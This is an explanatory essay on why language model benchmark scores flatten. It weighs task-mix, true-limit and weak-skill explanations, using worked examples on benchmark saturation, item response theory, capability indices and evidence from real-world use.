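# Why language model benchmark scores flatten: different real tasks, a true limit, or hard skills that stay weak

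## What it means for capability to plateau, and the three explanations

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text to write, answer questions, program and, more recently, carry out long tasks on a computer. Developers and outside researchers track these models' progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in a fixed way. Scores on a new benchmark usually rise quickly and then flatten. A plateau is a period when successive frontier models (the most capable models of their time) score about the same on some measure. People have argued for years about what plateaus mean.

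Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, show a typical plateau. Each of its 500 tasks starts from a real problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects, as the research group Epoch AI explains in *SWE-bench Verified*. The model receives the project's code and the report, edits the code, and succeeds if the edited code passes a set of automatic tests. Scores rose sharply after OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, but then progress slowed. OpenAI reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

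OpenAI asked whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark. Experienced engineers reviewed 138 problems that o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, did not solve reliably, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, such as automatic tests that reject a correct fix. So the benchmark accounts for part of the flattening. It was becoming saturated, which *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Koyejo, Sachan and colleagues, 2026) defines as no longer being able to distinguish the best models from one another. But about 56 of the problems had no such fault, and o3 did not solve those reliably either. The three explanations are competing accounts of failures like these.

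The task-mix explanation is that the benchmark may be a poor sample of the work people care about. Fixing well-described bugs in a dozen Python projects is one kind of programming, and while a model's score on it rises slowly, the model could be getting much better at other kinds, or no better at all. The true-limit explanation is that the models have reached something they cannot do, so more of the same kind of training will not help. The weak-skill explanation is that the failures come from a few hard skills that the models could learn but have not, because developers focus on what their tests measure.

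### How a model gets its skills

The difference between "cannot learn" and "has not learned" depends on how developers train these models, which happens in two stages. In pretraining, the model's internal numbers are adjusted over a vast amount of text and code so that it gets better at predicting each next fragment. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Post-training is everything the developer does to the model after that. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program or a grader scores each attempt, and the training procedure makes the model more likely to act as it did in the high-scoring attempts. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of one of its 2026 frontier models, credits the model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (getting a model to behave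 as its developer intends).

Reinforcement learning requires a score for every attempt, so it is easy to apply to a mathematics problem with a known answer and harder to apply to a task like judging which of five research ideas deserves a month of work. Benchmarks have built-in scoring, so developers can repeatedly adjust training to raise the score on a chosen one, a practice known as hillclimbing.

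### A score as a weighted sum

It helps to write a score down as a sum. Call a skill any ability that several tasks draw on and that can be strong or weak independently of other abilities. Sort the tasks of a benchmark by the hardest skill each one needs. Then

score = sum over skills of (share of tasks needing the skill) × (success rate on it)

The shares add up to 100% and together make up the task mix. Real use also has a task mix, though nobody knows it exactly. The formula is a simplification, since a long task can fail at any of a dozen steps that draw on different skills, but it lets us state the disagreement precisely.

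Suppose 60% of the tasks in a test are routine, 30% are medium and 10% are hard. A model succeeds on 98% of the routine tasks, 95% of the medium ones and 5% of the hard ones, so its score is 58.8 + 28.5 + 0.5 = 87.8%. Its successor succeeds on 99%, 97% and 5%, so its score is 59.4 + 29.1 + 0.5 = 89.0%. On a chart this looks like a plateau just short of the top. If the same two models are given work in which 20% of the tasks are routine, 30% are medium and 50% are hard, they score 50.6% and 51.4%. The curve is just as flat but far lower, so this work would not look nearly solved.

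So far we have assumed that the score on hard tasks stayed at 5%. Somebody who saw only the test totals, 87.8% and then 89.0%, could not tell whether it had. Suppose a different successor made no progress on routine or medium tasks but went from 5% to 17% on the hard ones. Its test score would be 58.8 + 28.5 + 1.7, which is also 89.0%.

| Model | Routine | Medium | Hard | Test (60/30/10) | Other work (20/30/50) |
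|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 98% | 95% | 5% | 87.8% | 50.6% |
| Successor A | 99% | 97% | 5% | 89.0% | 51.4% |
| Successor B | 98% | 95% | 17% | 89.0% | 56.6% |

The two successors tie on the test, but B has more than tripled its success rate on hard tasks and is five points ahead on the work where those tasks are common. Publishing the success rate for each kind of task would show this difference, but not why A is stuck at 5%. A's developer might have spent a year training it on hard tasks without improving its success rate, or might never have tried. Either way the scores would be the same, so people who agree about every score on the chart can still disagree about what the chart means.

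### The explanations in terms of the sum

The task-mix explanation concerns the share of each kind of task. Benchmark designers favour tasks that a machine can mark. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes benchmark tasks as mostly well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. It contrasts them with real workplace tasks, which are tangled up with other tasks and other people, whose goals may shift along the way, and whose results colleagues may disagree about afterwards. The Second Thoughts post *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* adds that AI may improve at different rates on different kinds of work. If so, scores on a test weighted towards the fast kinds will diverge from performance in a job weighted towards the slow kinds, even while success rates rise on every kind.

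The true-limit explanation holds that some success rates cannot rise past a level that current language models can exceed only at impractical cost, if at all, however developers train them. The definition includes cost because few sceptics think that a large enough model with unlimited data would still fail. Sceptics also differ in how much they claim. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, bases its forecast of an outright plateau on the idea that human thinking comes in two classes, of which language models handle only one. Thane Ruthenis, in *A Bear Case* (2025), is more guarded and expects progress to continue, but along dimensions that will not lead to artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. The view persists in Constantin (2026), whose *Stanford AI100 report* relays the judgment of Stanford's hundred-year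 study of AI that scaling, the practice of improving models through more data, more computing power and larger size, is hitting limits.

Under the weak-skill explanation, models could do better on the tasks they often fail, but their training does not improve the skills those tasks need. Whether those skills improve then depends largely on transfer, which means that training on some tasks improves performance on others that were not part of training. A developer who optimizes a model for examination questions also improves its planning and judgment if transfer is broad, but gets only a model that is very good at examinations if transfer is narrow. Models' abilities are certainly uneven. R&D World, in *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*, compares a Google system's gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with a test of reading analog clocks, on which the best model was right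 50.1% of the time and people 90.1%. Neglect seems a likelier explanation than a true limit, because it is hard to believe that a machine that can do olympiad mathematics could not learn to read clocks. Still, the two percentages are compatible with either explanation.

More than one explanation can be true at once. In the example, models could be at a true limit on half of the hard tasks and weak on the other half because nobody has trained them on those tasks, and the test could under-represent both halves. The explanation may also differ by skill, with neglect explaining poor clock reading and a true limit explaining some other weakness.

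A test's mix of tasks can also cause hard skills to stay weak. On the test above, raising the score on hard tasks by ten percentage points adds one point to the total, while the same improvement adds five on the other body of work. A developer who works to raise the test score therefore has little reason to spend money on hard tasks, but would start with them if they could measure the other work.

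### A flat benchmark, flat usefulness and flat general capability

People use "AI has plateaued" to mean at least three different things. The narrowest is that scores on one benchmark are flat, though ability in the same field may still be improving quickly. For example, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that frontier models went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months on the public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder programming benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI also estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken, so the exact scores are uncertain, but a 57-point rise is hard to explain if programming ability has stopped improving.

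Usefulness to a particular person can stay flat while capability rises. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly survey of AI news, judged in November 2026 that Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 was not appreciably better than its Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, he still recommends the new model for difficult, complex or long tasks. Everyday requests are nearly all routine, with success rates already close to the top, so the sum multiplies an improvement on hard tasks by a share near zero. Usefulness and capability can even move in opposite directions. In *AI #197*, Zvi found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the intelligence but "took steps back on many forms of usefulness". These are one heavy user's impressions, not measurements.

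*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) measures usefulness by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability. At 80% success, the horizons Naam derives from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed in its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap between benchmarks and use doesn't show that usefulness is flat, because OpenAI's internal horizon was also growing, though much more slowly than the benchmark-based forecasts.

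General capability is the broadest of the three, and no single test measures it. Epoch AI, in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, found that models tend to improve on many benchmarks at once, so one underlying dimension accounts for most of the variation in scores. This makes it possible to build a capability index, a single scale that combines many benchmarks by estimating the models' ability and the benchmarks' difficulty together. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

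An index can also flatten. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the next model to set a record, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5 almost a year later. Each score is uncertain by several points, so there may have been some progress in between, or none. Either way, this was a temporary plateau in general capability by any ordinary reading.

Overall capability was still rising in December 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 index points a year since September 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the skills that matter to AI research are also improving fast.

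### Why a forecaster needs to know which explanation holds

How to read particular flat curves, including the next one, remains in dispute, and the explanations lead to quite different forecasts. Successor A, for example, scores 89.0% on the test and 51.4% on the work where half the tasks are hard. If the hard tasks are at a true limit, perfecting everything else would raise the second figure only to 52.5%, and it would stay there.

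If the skill is at 5% because developers have neglected it, next year's score depends on whether they decide to work on it. As long as they ignore it, the score hardly moves, and the curve looks the same as it would at a true limit. If they find a way to train the skill and raise it to 60%, the score on the hard-heavy work jumps to about 79%. A forecaster who accepts the weak-skill explanation should therefore expect long plateaus that end suddenly, and should watch what developers have started to measure.

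According to the task-mix explanation, the test measures the wrong mix of tasks, and real models could be in the same position as successor B. If B gains another 12 percentage points on hard tasks, its test score rises only from 89.0% to 90.2%, which looks like one more year of stagnation, while its score on the other work rises from 56.6% to 62.6%. The opposite mismatch is also possible, where test scores rise quickly because models improve at tasks few people need.

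Recent results show that a low or flat score need not mean models have reached a true limit. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026. By June, its Claude Fable 5 had reached 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The earlier model's low score therefore did not reflect a true limit, but we cannot tell from the scores whether targeted training or general improvement produced the gain.

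Scores on SWE-bench Verified did not stay flat for long. In April 2026, about two months after OpenAI's audit, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. Some of that jump may come from memorization, because OpenAI had found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce solutions or problem details from some of the tasks. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* attacked forecasts drawn from straight lines on graphs, but its author added "It looks like I was wrong!" in a 2026 note on the essay.

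## Flat scores that come from the test itself

SWE-bench Verified scores looked flat for six months partly because of faults in the benchmark. This can happen with any test, so a forecaster who sees a flat curve should first check whether the models kept improving in ways the test could not register. A test with this problem no longer measures even its own kind of task, whereas in the task-mix explanation it does that well enough but people need other kinds.

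### How a test hides progress

Suppose a 500-item test has 450 items that every frontier model solves, 20 that are hard but fair, and 30 that are faulty because the recorded answer is wrong or the automatic check rejects correct work. The 450 solved items no longer help compare the models. A model that also solves half of the 20 fair items scores 460 out of 500, or 92%. A perfect model scores 94%, and no later model can score higher unless it happens to reproduce the errors in the key.

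In this example, answering all of the hard items correctly instead of half of them raises the score by two points. The 92% score also overstates how much work remains. Of the model's 40 failures, 30 are errors in the answer key, so the model fails on about 2% of the subject rather than 8%.

OpenAI's audit found serious faults in about 82 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. If no model could pass those, the highest possible score would be about 84%. Claude Mythos Preview later scored 93.9%, so it must have passed at least around 50 of them. Some faults make a task unfair but not impossible. For example, a check may require a detail missing from the problem report, and a model can guess that detail or remember it from training. A score well above the estimated ceiling is therefore a reason to suspect memorization.

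Sampling noise hides progress too. The 500 items are a sample of all the items the designers could have written, and a different sample would give a slightly different score. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference. For a score p on n items it is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

A score of 92% on 500 items has a standard error of √(0.92 × 0.08 / 500) = 0.012, or 1.2 points. If two models score near 92% and their errors are independent, the gap between them has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation only for gaps of roughly 3.4 points or more. Two models a point apart could easily change places on another 500 items. The designers would need nearly 6,000 items to reduce the standard error of the gap to half a point.

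This is a little too pessimistic, because both models answer the same items and an unusually hard selection lowers both scores. But accounting for that may not help much. Suppose the better model solves 15 items that the other fails, and fails 10 that the other solves. It leads by five items, or one point, and the standard error of that lead is also about one point.

Models with nearly equal scores on one test can be far apart on another. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) collects public scores up to March 2026. The top five models on SWE-bench Verified were within 1.3 points of one another on that test, but 9.1 points apart on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The contrast is partly an effect of choosing the models by their SWE-bench Verified scores, but that choice does not explain the 9.1-point spread on GPQA Diamond.

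Finally, most of a test's items may be about equally difficult. Scores then stay near zero until models reach that level, rise sharply, and flatten again near the top. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, gives the example of FrontierMath, which had 300 problems in its main tiers, so a jump of 20 percentage points means 60 more solved problems. The same jump, and the same flat stretch after it, could come from a broad improvement in mathematics or from models learning one skill that 60 similar problems all needed.

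### How many benchmarks have saturated

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues studied how common the problem is. They took 60 text benchmarks, nearly all from major developers' technical reports, and recorded 14 properties of each, including its age, size and languages, who wrote the items, and whether the test data are public.

A benchmark counts as saturated only if it fails to separate the best models and their scores are close to the highest achievable. If the scores cluster well below that level, the researchers call it stagnation. Stagnation can end, and their example is the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles on which scores stayed low until a new type of model did much better.

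To measure saturation they compare the spread among the top five models with the uncertainty in the scores:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the spread is small compared with the uncertainty, and it falls towards 0 as the spread grows relative to the uncertainty. Akhtar and colleagues call 0.7 or more high and 0.9 or more very high. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the top five models score between 98.2% and 99.2%, a spread of 1.0 point. The uncertainty is 3.4 points, so R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert-level questions, the spread is 11.4 points and the index is 0.22.

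The uncertainty in these examples is surprisingly large. The published standard error for the MATH-500 gap is 3.4 points, but the ordinary formula gives about 0.7, which would make the index about 0.14. The published numbers match the ordinary formula with the number of items replaced by its square root, so that 500 items count as about 22. Some extra uncertainty is sensible, since items resemble one another and developers run the same test in different ways. But the amount added largely determines how many benchmarks have an index above 0.7.

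By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks (48%) have high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. The share rises from 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old to 54.5% among those more than five years old, but this trend is not statistically significant by itself. In a regression that included all the properties, age and the number of items had the most consistent effects. The effect of the number of items comes partly from how the index is calculated, because a test with more items has a smaller standard error and therefore a lower index for the same spread.

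They also tested six hypotheses about what makes a benchmark wear out:

| Hypothesis | Benchmarks compared | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Public tests saturate faster than hidden ones | 56 public, 4 hidden | No meaningful difference |
| English-only tests saturate faster than multilingual ones | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | English-only tests are more saturated, but also 16 months older on average |
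| Human-written tests last longer than synthetic ones | Grouped by who or what produced the items | Expert-written tests are less saturated at similar ages; synthetic tests are too new to judge |
| Multiple-choice and similar formats saturate faster than open answers | 28 closed, 31 open | No meaningful difference |
| Older and more popular tests saturate faster | All 60 | Age matters; citations add nothing significant once age is in the analysis |
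| Tests that follow templates saturate faster | 14 with templates, 46 without | No significant difference |

The result for hidden tests is the most surprising, since many designers keep their answers secret to make a benchmark last. Secrecy stops a model from memorizing particular answers, but developers can still learn what kind of question the test contains and train on similar ones, and models can still get better at the subject. However, there are only four hidden benchmarks, so a moderate benefit from secrecy could easily go unnoticed.

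Expert writers seem to help because they produce varied and deliberately difficult problems, which leave fewer superficial patterns for a model to exploit. In the 500-item test, they supply more than 20 items that are both hard and fair. ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, still separated the best models after years of use. Crowdsourced benchmarks are older on average, so some of the experts' apparent advantage may come from their benchmarks being newer.

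In one worked example, LiveBench has an index of 0.99, yet the best models score only about 79%, and its designers regularly replace questions to prevent memorization. Akhtar and colleagues interpret this as stagnation. The formula doesn't account for how far scores are from the maximum, so a high index could mean either that the test is worn out or that a group of models has got stuck at the same level. Distinguishing between the two requires knowing how difficult the remaining items are.

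### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Item response theory, a statistical method from human testing, estimates the difficulty of items and the ability of test-takers together. In a common version, the probability that a test-taker solves an item is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

The logistic curve gives a test-taker's chance of success on an item from the test-taker's ability C, the item's difficulty D, and a slope a that determines how sharply the item separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. With a slope of 1, the chance is 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, 88% when it is two units above, and 27% when it is one unit below.

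Nobody observes C or D directly, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce the record of which test-takers solved which items. An item that only strong test-takers solve gets a high difficulty, and a test-taker who solves such items gets a high ability.

The same curve shows why scores flatten even when progress is steady. Suppose that ability grows by exactly one unit a year, and that a whole test behaves like a single item with a slope of 1. The last column adds the 6% of wrong keys from the earlier example:

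| Year | Ability minus difficulty | Score | Gain in the year | Score with 6% wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 4.7% | | 4.5% |
| 1 | −2 | 11.9% | 7.2 | 11.2% |
| 2 | −1 | 26.9% | 15.0 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0 | 50.0% | 23.1 | 47.0% |
| 4 | 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 | 68.7% |
| 5 | 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 | 82.8% |
| 6 | 3 | 95.3% | 7.2 | 89.5% |
| 7 | 4 | 98.2% | 2.9 | 92.3% |

The yearly gain climbs from 7 points to 23 and then falls to 3, even though ability grows at the same rate throughout. Extra ability helps most on items that the model solves about half the time. It makes little difference on items that are far too hard for the model or that it already solves almost every time, and near the end of the curve it already solves nearly all items that reliably. So scores on a fixed test flatten near the top even when progress is steady. A curve would have to flatten earlier than this to be evidence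 of a slowdown.

Scores can flatten because of the test even when they are far from the maximum. Suppose half of the items have difficulty 0, half have difficulty 6, and all have a slope of 2. A model with ability 2 scores 49.1%, and a model with ability 4 scores 50.9%. Because two units of ability add less than two percentage points, someone looking at the chart might well conclude that the models had reached a true limit. But a model with ability 6 scores 75%, and one with ability 8 scores 99%. Analyzing the individual items would have revealed the gap in difficulty long before models reached those scores.

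### Joining many tests into one index

A single test can distinguish between models only within a limited range of ability. The original GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, though GPT-2 was much better. Two strong recent models would both get nearly everything right on an easy test from 2019. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines easy and hard tests into one scale that covers a wider range. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this method.

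They use the logistic curve from item response theory but treat each whole benchmark as one item, because developers often publish only a total score:

score of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_b × (C_m − D_b)))

Each model has one ability value, C_m. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D_b, and a slope, a_b, which is steep if its tasks are all about equally hard. The data are 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. Models can still be compared if their tests overlap. If one model took an easy and a medium test, and another took the medium test and a hard one, the medium test links them. To keep enough overlap, the researchers left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer.

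The fit does not determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. For example, adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty changes no predicted score. Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, the ability of frontier models rises by about 0.55 units a year in a roughly straight line. They did not use release dates in the fit, so they did not assume the straight line.

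An index built this way can reveal progress that saturated tests no longer show, but it has some of the same faults. Errors in the answer key put the ceiling below 100%, and guessing on four-option questions puts the floor at 25%, so the curve needs extra terms for both. It is also hard to tell how difficult the newest and hardest benchmarks are when almost every model scores near zero, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates their difficulty. The weighting is somewhat arbitrary too, because splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence.

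A single ability number can also hide a weak skill. Claude models did better than their overall ability predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where an image was taken. If one skill stopped improving while the others got better, the overall number would still rise.

### Does the vertical axis have a unit?

Anyone who says progress has slowed is comparing the size of this year's gain with last year's. Some critics argue that no measure of AI capability supports such comparisons. Lizka argues that the meaning of a ten-point gain depends on how many tasks of similar difficulty the designer included in that part of the test, so the score can rank models but can't measure the distance between them. Combining benchmarks may not solve this, since they share many of the same biases. Lizka suggests that 20 benchmarks with the same trend might amount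 to only three independent observations.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, extends the objection to the index itself. The distances between models depend on the choice of the logistic curve. On that curve, going from 88% to 98% takes 1.9 units of ability, while going from 50% to 60% takes only 0.4. On a straight line, the two gains would be equal. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the data just as well, explaining 86.8% of the variation against 86.4% for the logistic curve, so we can't tell from the scores which distances are right.

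Benchmarks also change as models improve, because designers write new ones to separate the current models. If new tests have steeper slopes, a small gain in ability produces a large gain in score. The fitting procedure can separate the effect of better models from that of sharper tests only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape. If that assumption is wrong, a real slowdown could look like steady progress, or the reverse. Lewis estimates that benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones. This is consistent with sharper tests distorting the index, but Lewis admits that it is also consistent with the index having corrected for the change properly.

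One reply is to use quantities that have a meaning outside the test. Lizka is more comfortable with time horizons, studies of how much faster people work with AI help, and the profits that AI agents make. A four-hour task is twice as long as a two-hour one, regardless of which curve anyone chooses. Ho and colleagues found that their ability scale predicts time horizons fairly well. Each extra 0.55 units, a year of typical progress, multiplies the horizon by about 7.6, so task length grows exponentially when ability on their scale rises in a straight line.

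Lewis accepts that hours are real units but denies that capability is proportional to them. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of Opus 4.6 at 719. If capability were proportional to minutes, this one update would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, which is hard to believe. Task length also depends on the skill of the people the researchers time. Lewis considers money the least bad unit because what customers will pay for an upgrade at least shows what it is worth to them. However, economic effects arrive late and depend on much besides the model.

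Thermometers once had a similar problem. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, so thermometers filled with them disagreed between their fixed points, and physicists needed a theory of heat to settle what an equal step in temperature was. AI has no comparable theory yet. The *ADELE technical blog* describes one attempt at firmer measurement, which rates every test item on 18 dimensions according to the abilities it demands, so that an item's difficulty no longer depends on which models happened to fail it.

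The objection weakens claims about slowing much more than claims about stopping. Stretching or squeezing the axis changes the size of every gain, but it cannot reverse the order of two models or separate two that are equally able. Whether new models are better than last year's therefore doesn't depend on the scale, provided that the tests are precise enough to detect a difference. A claim that progress has halved needs a stated unit, because in the same year it may be true when progress is measured in index points and false when it is measured in hours.

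## First explanation: tests and real use contain different tasks

In its strongest form, the task-mix explanation can be true even if models are still improving at every task. Someone may see no progress because the older model could already do nearly all of their work, or because their work includes complications that test designers leave out. They may also have given each better model harder work, so that it fails about as often as the last one did. These three causes produce different patterns in records of how people use AI.

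### Everyday tasks leave little room for improvement

In the sceptical essay *A Bear Case*, Thane Ruthenis argued that models' precision in handling ideas was no longer improving as fast as it had between GPT-3 and GPT-4. In the long discussion that followed, a commenter replied that it was probably improving about as quickly as before, but that tasks differ by many orders of magnitude in how much precision they need. Models are already precise enough for much of what people ask, the commenter argued, so even doubling their precision makes little visible difference there. The commenter's own work needed about as much precision as the best models could offer, and progress there felt very rapid.

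This kind of precision has no unit, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 90% of an everyday user's tasks need a precision below 100, and the other 10% are spread evenly over the four tenfold steps from 100 to 1,000,000. A researcher's tasks are spread evenly over the two tenfold steps from 1,000 to 100,000. If a new model raises the available precision from 1,000 to 10,000, the share of tasks it can do rises from 92.5% to 95% for the everyday user, who may not notice, and from none to half for the researcher. The two would therefore disagree about whether AI has plateaued.

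Willison (2026), a programmer who often writes about language models, described an experience similar to the researcher's. He thought GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, were only incrementally better than their predecessors, but enough to cross an "invisible capability line" beyond which many much harder coding problems became feasible.

Much of what people ask for is far from that line. For the June edition of its Economic Index, a regular study of how people use its Claude models, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations by what Claude produced. In its chat app and Cowork, a product for longer tasks, explanations made up 17% of conversations, documents and reports 15%, and guidance 11%. Among work conversations, a typical explanation used about a fifth as many tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) as the median conversation, while building an app used more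 than three times as many.

Opus, Anthropic's more capable class of model, handled 10% of those conversations but 54% of sessions in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Part of that gap probably comes from who has access to which model. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) found that paying users, who can choose any class, picked Opus for 55% of computing and mathematics tasks and 45% of educational ones. People seem to choose the stronger model for harder work, though the difference is modest when everyone has the choice. Programmers' habits also vary a lot. Cursor (2026), which makes a popular AI coding tool, found that 81% of its heaviest users ran subagents (helpers that a main agent starts and directs) on one day in June, compared with 15% of users in the middle of the range. A model that got much better at directing subagents would improve the first group's work but barely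 affect the second's.

These figures show that many requests are simple, but not that models already do them well. Anthropic's data give some evidence that they do. In the January edition, Anthropic reported that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer, so Claude should do better than average on the short requests common in chat apps.

How much room for improvement remains depends heavily on how success is defined. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, with a model judging each outcome from the transcript. In sessions that changed code, people in software jobs had at least partial success 89% of the time. Only 34% of these sessions reached what Anthropic calls verified success, which also requires hard evidence such as a passing test or the user's explicit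 confirmation. The 34% figure is surely too low, since plenty of people get what they wanted and leave without running a test or saying so. But the claim that everyday work is nearly solved relies on the 89% figure, which includes half-finished work.

The argument also implies that people with hard tasks should have noticed the improvement all along, but in early 2025 some of them had not.

### Real tasks are messier than test tasks

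In March 2025 a founder of a security start-up published an essay about the gap between models' test scores and the company's experience with them. Since June 2024 the company had been working on a tool that searches large codebases for security holes, a job businesses otherwise pay human testers to do. Within three months Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the company replaced OpenAI's GPT-4o with it in parts of the tool, the results improved so much that the company's internal benchmark began to saturate.

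Then progress nearly stopped. The October 2024 update that users nicknamed Claude 3.6 brought a minor gain, and Claude 3.7 brought an even smaller one. OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, brought none despite their impressive test scores. The tool kept getting better, but the founder credited ordinary engineering. Most of the other AI start-up founders the founder talked to had seen the same pattern in different industries.

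Public security tests at the time were a poor match for this work. They gave a model either an isolated block of code or a web application of under a thousand lines with an explicit description of the challenge. The start-up's tool had to navigate a codebase too large for the model to read at once, infer what the application should protect, and understand the code well enough to find where the protection failed.

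Test scores can rise much faster than such a tool improves. Suppose an older model spots the flaw in an isolated piece of code 60% of the time and its successor 90%. In a real codebase, the model must also find the right piece of code and ignore harmless oddities. Suppose both models manage that 30% of the time. If the two parts are independent, the older model does the whole job 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of the time and the successor 27%. The test score rises by 30 points but the success rate on the whole job rises by only 9, and even a perfect test score would raise that rate only to 30%.

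The founder suspected that training models for conversation made the second part worse. Security engineers at large companies already have more alerts than they can handle, so the tool had to report only problems that affected a live product. Models instructed to do this complied only sometimes. They kept flagging "potential" problems, as if a developer in a chat window had asked for comments on the code. In a chat this is a minor nuisance, but a system that chains many model calls passes the false alarms on, and somebody has to read them.

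Commenters disagreed about how much the essay proved. The founder had wondered whether AI companies were training on the test answers. One commenter pointed to a leaderboard from the search company Kagi, which says its questions are not online. GPT-4.5 scored 69% there, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 53% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 44%. Models had apparently improved at self-contained questions they could not have memorized, and the commenter concluded that the test scores were genuine but did not track usefulness.

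Another commenter, who worked on the same kind of security tool, had also found OpenAI's reasoning models no help but thought all three Claude releases were big improvements. This commenter wasn't sure whether the reasoning models lacked the ability or just needed different prompts. Others asked whether the internal benchmark could still measure improvement, since it had begun to saturate after the first switch. One noted that the work would probably take a human professional well over an hour, longer than the tasks models could then complete reliably. On that view, the models were improving but were still too far below the required level for the improvement to show.

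The founder's answers rule out some of this. The tool levelled off below the standard of a human professional, and the models still made errors that the founder would not expect from one, so there was plenty of room to improve at the work even if there was none on the benchmark. But the company had not tried GPT-4.5, because it cost too much. The essay is good evidence that one demanding application got little from about seven months of new models. It predates the models that impressed Willison, and it doesn't show whether the models or the company's use of them caused the plateau.

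*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides a better-controlled comparison, using a software company's records. It measures how many pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) each developer submitted before and after starting to use AI. In code repositories created since 2022, the number rose by 44%. In older ones, which include a core that the company began writing in 2012, it rose by 12%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two groups is statistically significant. We would expect this if AI helps less with old code full of undocumented decisions, and most test tasks contain little such code. However, the newer repositories also use more modern technology, so age may not be the reason.

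The messiness of real tasks explains why a test misleads people about a model's usefulness, but not why models fail to get better at the messy parts. In the calculation above, the 30% could reflect a true limit or a skill that nobody has trained. The founder's complaint about conversational habits suggests a lack of training. METR's disputed study of whether maintainers would accept AI code that passes a benchmark's tests raises the same question.

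### People bring harder tasks to better models

People choose which tasks to give a model, and a better model changes which tasks seem worth giving it. Neither argument so far accounts for this. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, and its users bring it 80% easy tasks and 20% hard ones. It succeeds 72 + 8 = 80% of the time. Its successor succeeds on 95% of easy tasks and 70% of hard ones, so users bring it more hard tasks. If the mix is now 40% easy and 60% hard, the successor still succeeds 38 + 42 = 80% of the time.

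| Model | Easy | Hard | Old requests (80/20) | New requests (40/60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 90% | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Successor | 95% | 70% | 90% | 80% |

A chart of success in real use would look flat because it would contain only the two 80s. Yet the successor scores 10 points higher than the old model on the old requests and 20 points higher on the new ones. Users are better off because the model now completes 42 hard tasks in every hundred requests, up from 8.

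This mechanism can flatten a measure only when users pick the tasks, as they do for satisfaction ratings or the share of AI-written code that developers accept, so it can't flatten scores on a fixed test such as SWE-bench Verified.

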